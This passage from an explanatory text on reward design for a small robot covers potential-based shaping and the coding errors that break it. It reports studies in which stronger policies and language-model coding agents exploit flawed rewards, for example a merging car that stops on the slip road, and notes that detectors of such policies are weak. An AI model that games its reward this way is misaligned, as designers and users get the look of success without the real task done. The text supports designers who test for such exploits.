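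Suppose the robot earns 1 for each marker it reaches in order, and the potential is the distance its wheels have rolled since the last marker, divided by 10 m and capped at 1. The potential resets to zero at each marker. Circling raises the potential, so at first the robot earns about 0.003 per step. After 10 m the potential stays at 1, and with γ = 0.999 each further step reduces the reward by 0.001. Over an endless run, these losses cancel the gains, so circling has a return of zero, while patrolling has a return of about 2.5, however badly the odometry drifts.

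Three programming choices can break the cancellation:

- **Revising an old estimate.** Suppose odometry puts the robot 6 m past a marker, and a camera then corrects this to 4 m. If the program subtracts the potential it stored for 6 m, the robot pays back the 2 m of false progress. If the program recalculates the previous position as well, the robot keeps that reward and may earn it again.
- **Leaving out γ.** A program that uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.999 in the learning algorithm gives the circling robot a return of 0.85.
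- **Ignoring the end of the run.** If a run stops after 40 seconds with the potential at 1, the circling robot keeps 0.67. The program has to set the final potential to zero, which takes this amount back.

The guarantee covers only the shaping reward, so if the camera mistakes a poster for the next marker, the robot keeps the full point it wrongly received. Shaping also cannot replace a missing true reward, because on its own it gives every policy the same return.

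### Stronger policies

A reward that passes the test after brief training can fail later. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed rewards. The tasks were an Atari game and simulations of traffic, epidemic control and insulin dosing. For five of the rewards, stronger policies earned less true reward, and in four of these, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

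In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small policies merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left the passengers stuck.

Besides larger networks, more training lowered the true reward in the Atari game, and finer control of acceleration lowered it in the traffic task. In the epidemic task, more infection testing gave the policy better information, but the true reward fell slightly. A better sensor may therefore help a robot exploit flaws in its reward as well as do its task.

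Most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true reward, even under the policies that exploited them. Pan and colleagues also tested three detectors of bad policies, which compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Given a random bad policy and a random acceptable one, each detector picked out the bad one less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tasks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

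Later evidence on stronger learners is mixed and comes mainly from language models. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although every model still had a gap. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests distinguished them. In contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found reward hacking in a coding task only above a certain model size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward in small text-based worlds widened the gap between the visible and hidden rewards.

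These results are compatible because a strong coding model can infer what the user wants from a written specification, while a robot policy trained from scratch has only the reward to learn from. Pan and colleagues' experiments are therefore the closer comparison for a small robot, although none of them used a physical robot.

A designer should therefore repeat step 6 after training the robot for longer, enlarging its network or giving it a better sensor. If the robot exploits the reward in a tenth of all runs, a random sample of 29 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs. The designer should also check the highest-scoring runs, because successful exploits tend to be among them.

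### Reward code written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code. In the best-known method, *Eureka*, a language model receives the simulator's source code and a task description, proposes several rewards, and revises the best one after seeing the training results. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A successor, *DrEureka*, also chose how to vary the simulator's physics, and its walking policies worked on a real robot without further training.

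*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a physical four-fingered hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand had to hold an object clear of its palm and rotate it. The researchers made two changes to Eureka. They listed every available variable and its type in the prompt, because the simulator had more than 70 variables and the models kept misusing them. They also let the language model set the size of the success bonus and the penalty for ending a run early.

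The task score counts the small target rotations the hand completes in an episode. With both changes, the score was above 1 in 84% of episodes for rewards written by GPT-4o, compared with 0% under the original prompt. The figures for four other models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were between 10% and 31%. Each candidate reward had a trial of 150 million simulated steps, and only the best went on to 8 billion.

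| Reward | Rotations per episode | Episode length (s) | Variables used | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.92 | 27.2 | 66 | 111 |
| Written by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 | 7 | 24 |

These are simulated results for the best policy from each reward. The shorter episodes suggest that the hand turned the object faster but lost it sooner. On the physical hand, policies from the generated rewards were faster and more stable than those from the human-written reward.

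The generated rewards could use privileged information from the simulator that the hand could not sense. The first policy the researchers trained could use it too, and they then distilled that policy into one that uses only touch and joint readings. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) likewise provides the exact positions of the gripper and the goal in its prompt. People who write rewards themselves also use privileged information. For example, the reward for the four-legged robot in *PointWalker* (2026) uses noise-free simulator data.

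Without a simulator, the search takes a lot of time and work. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that methods like Eureka need many full training runs. Field and colleagues tried 20 rewards in each search. At 20 minutes of practice per reward, roughly what the A1 needed to learn to walk, a physical robot would need almost seven hours for each search. Someone would also have to measure the robot's true progress after each reward, because the language model needs that result to choose the next one.

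Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues design rewards without training runs. Two language models first agree on a few features that a program can compute from the available observations. The researchers then invent outcomes with different feature values, ask which of two is better, and fit a weight to each feature. This produced better rewards than asking a language model for the whole function. Asking directly often worked no better with an extremely detailed description of the true reward than with no description.

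Their tests covered epidemic rules, insulin dosing and simulated motorway driving, but no physical robot. Limiting the features to available observations would suit a robot that cannot sense its position, and a designer could do this by including only the robot's own sensor readings in an explicit list of variables like Field and colleagues'. The resulting reward function could still reward circling, so the designer would have to script and score the same failures as for a hand-written one.
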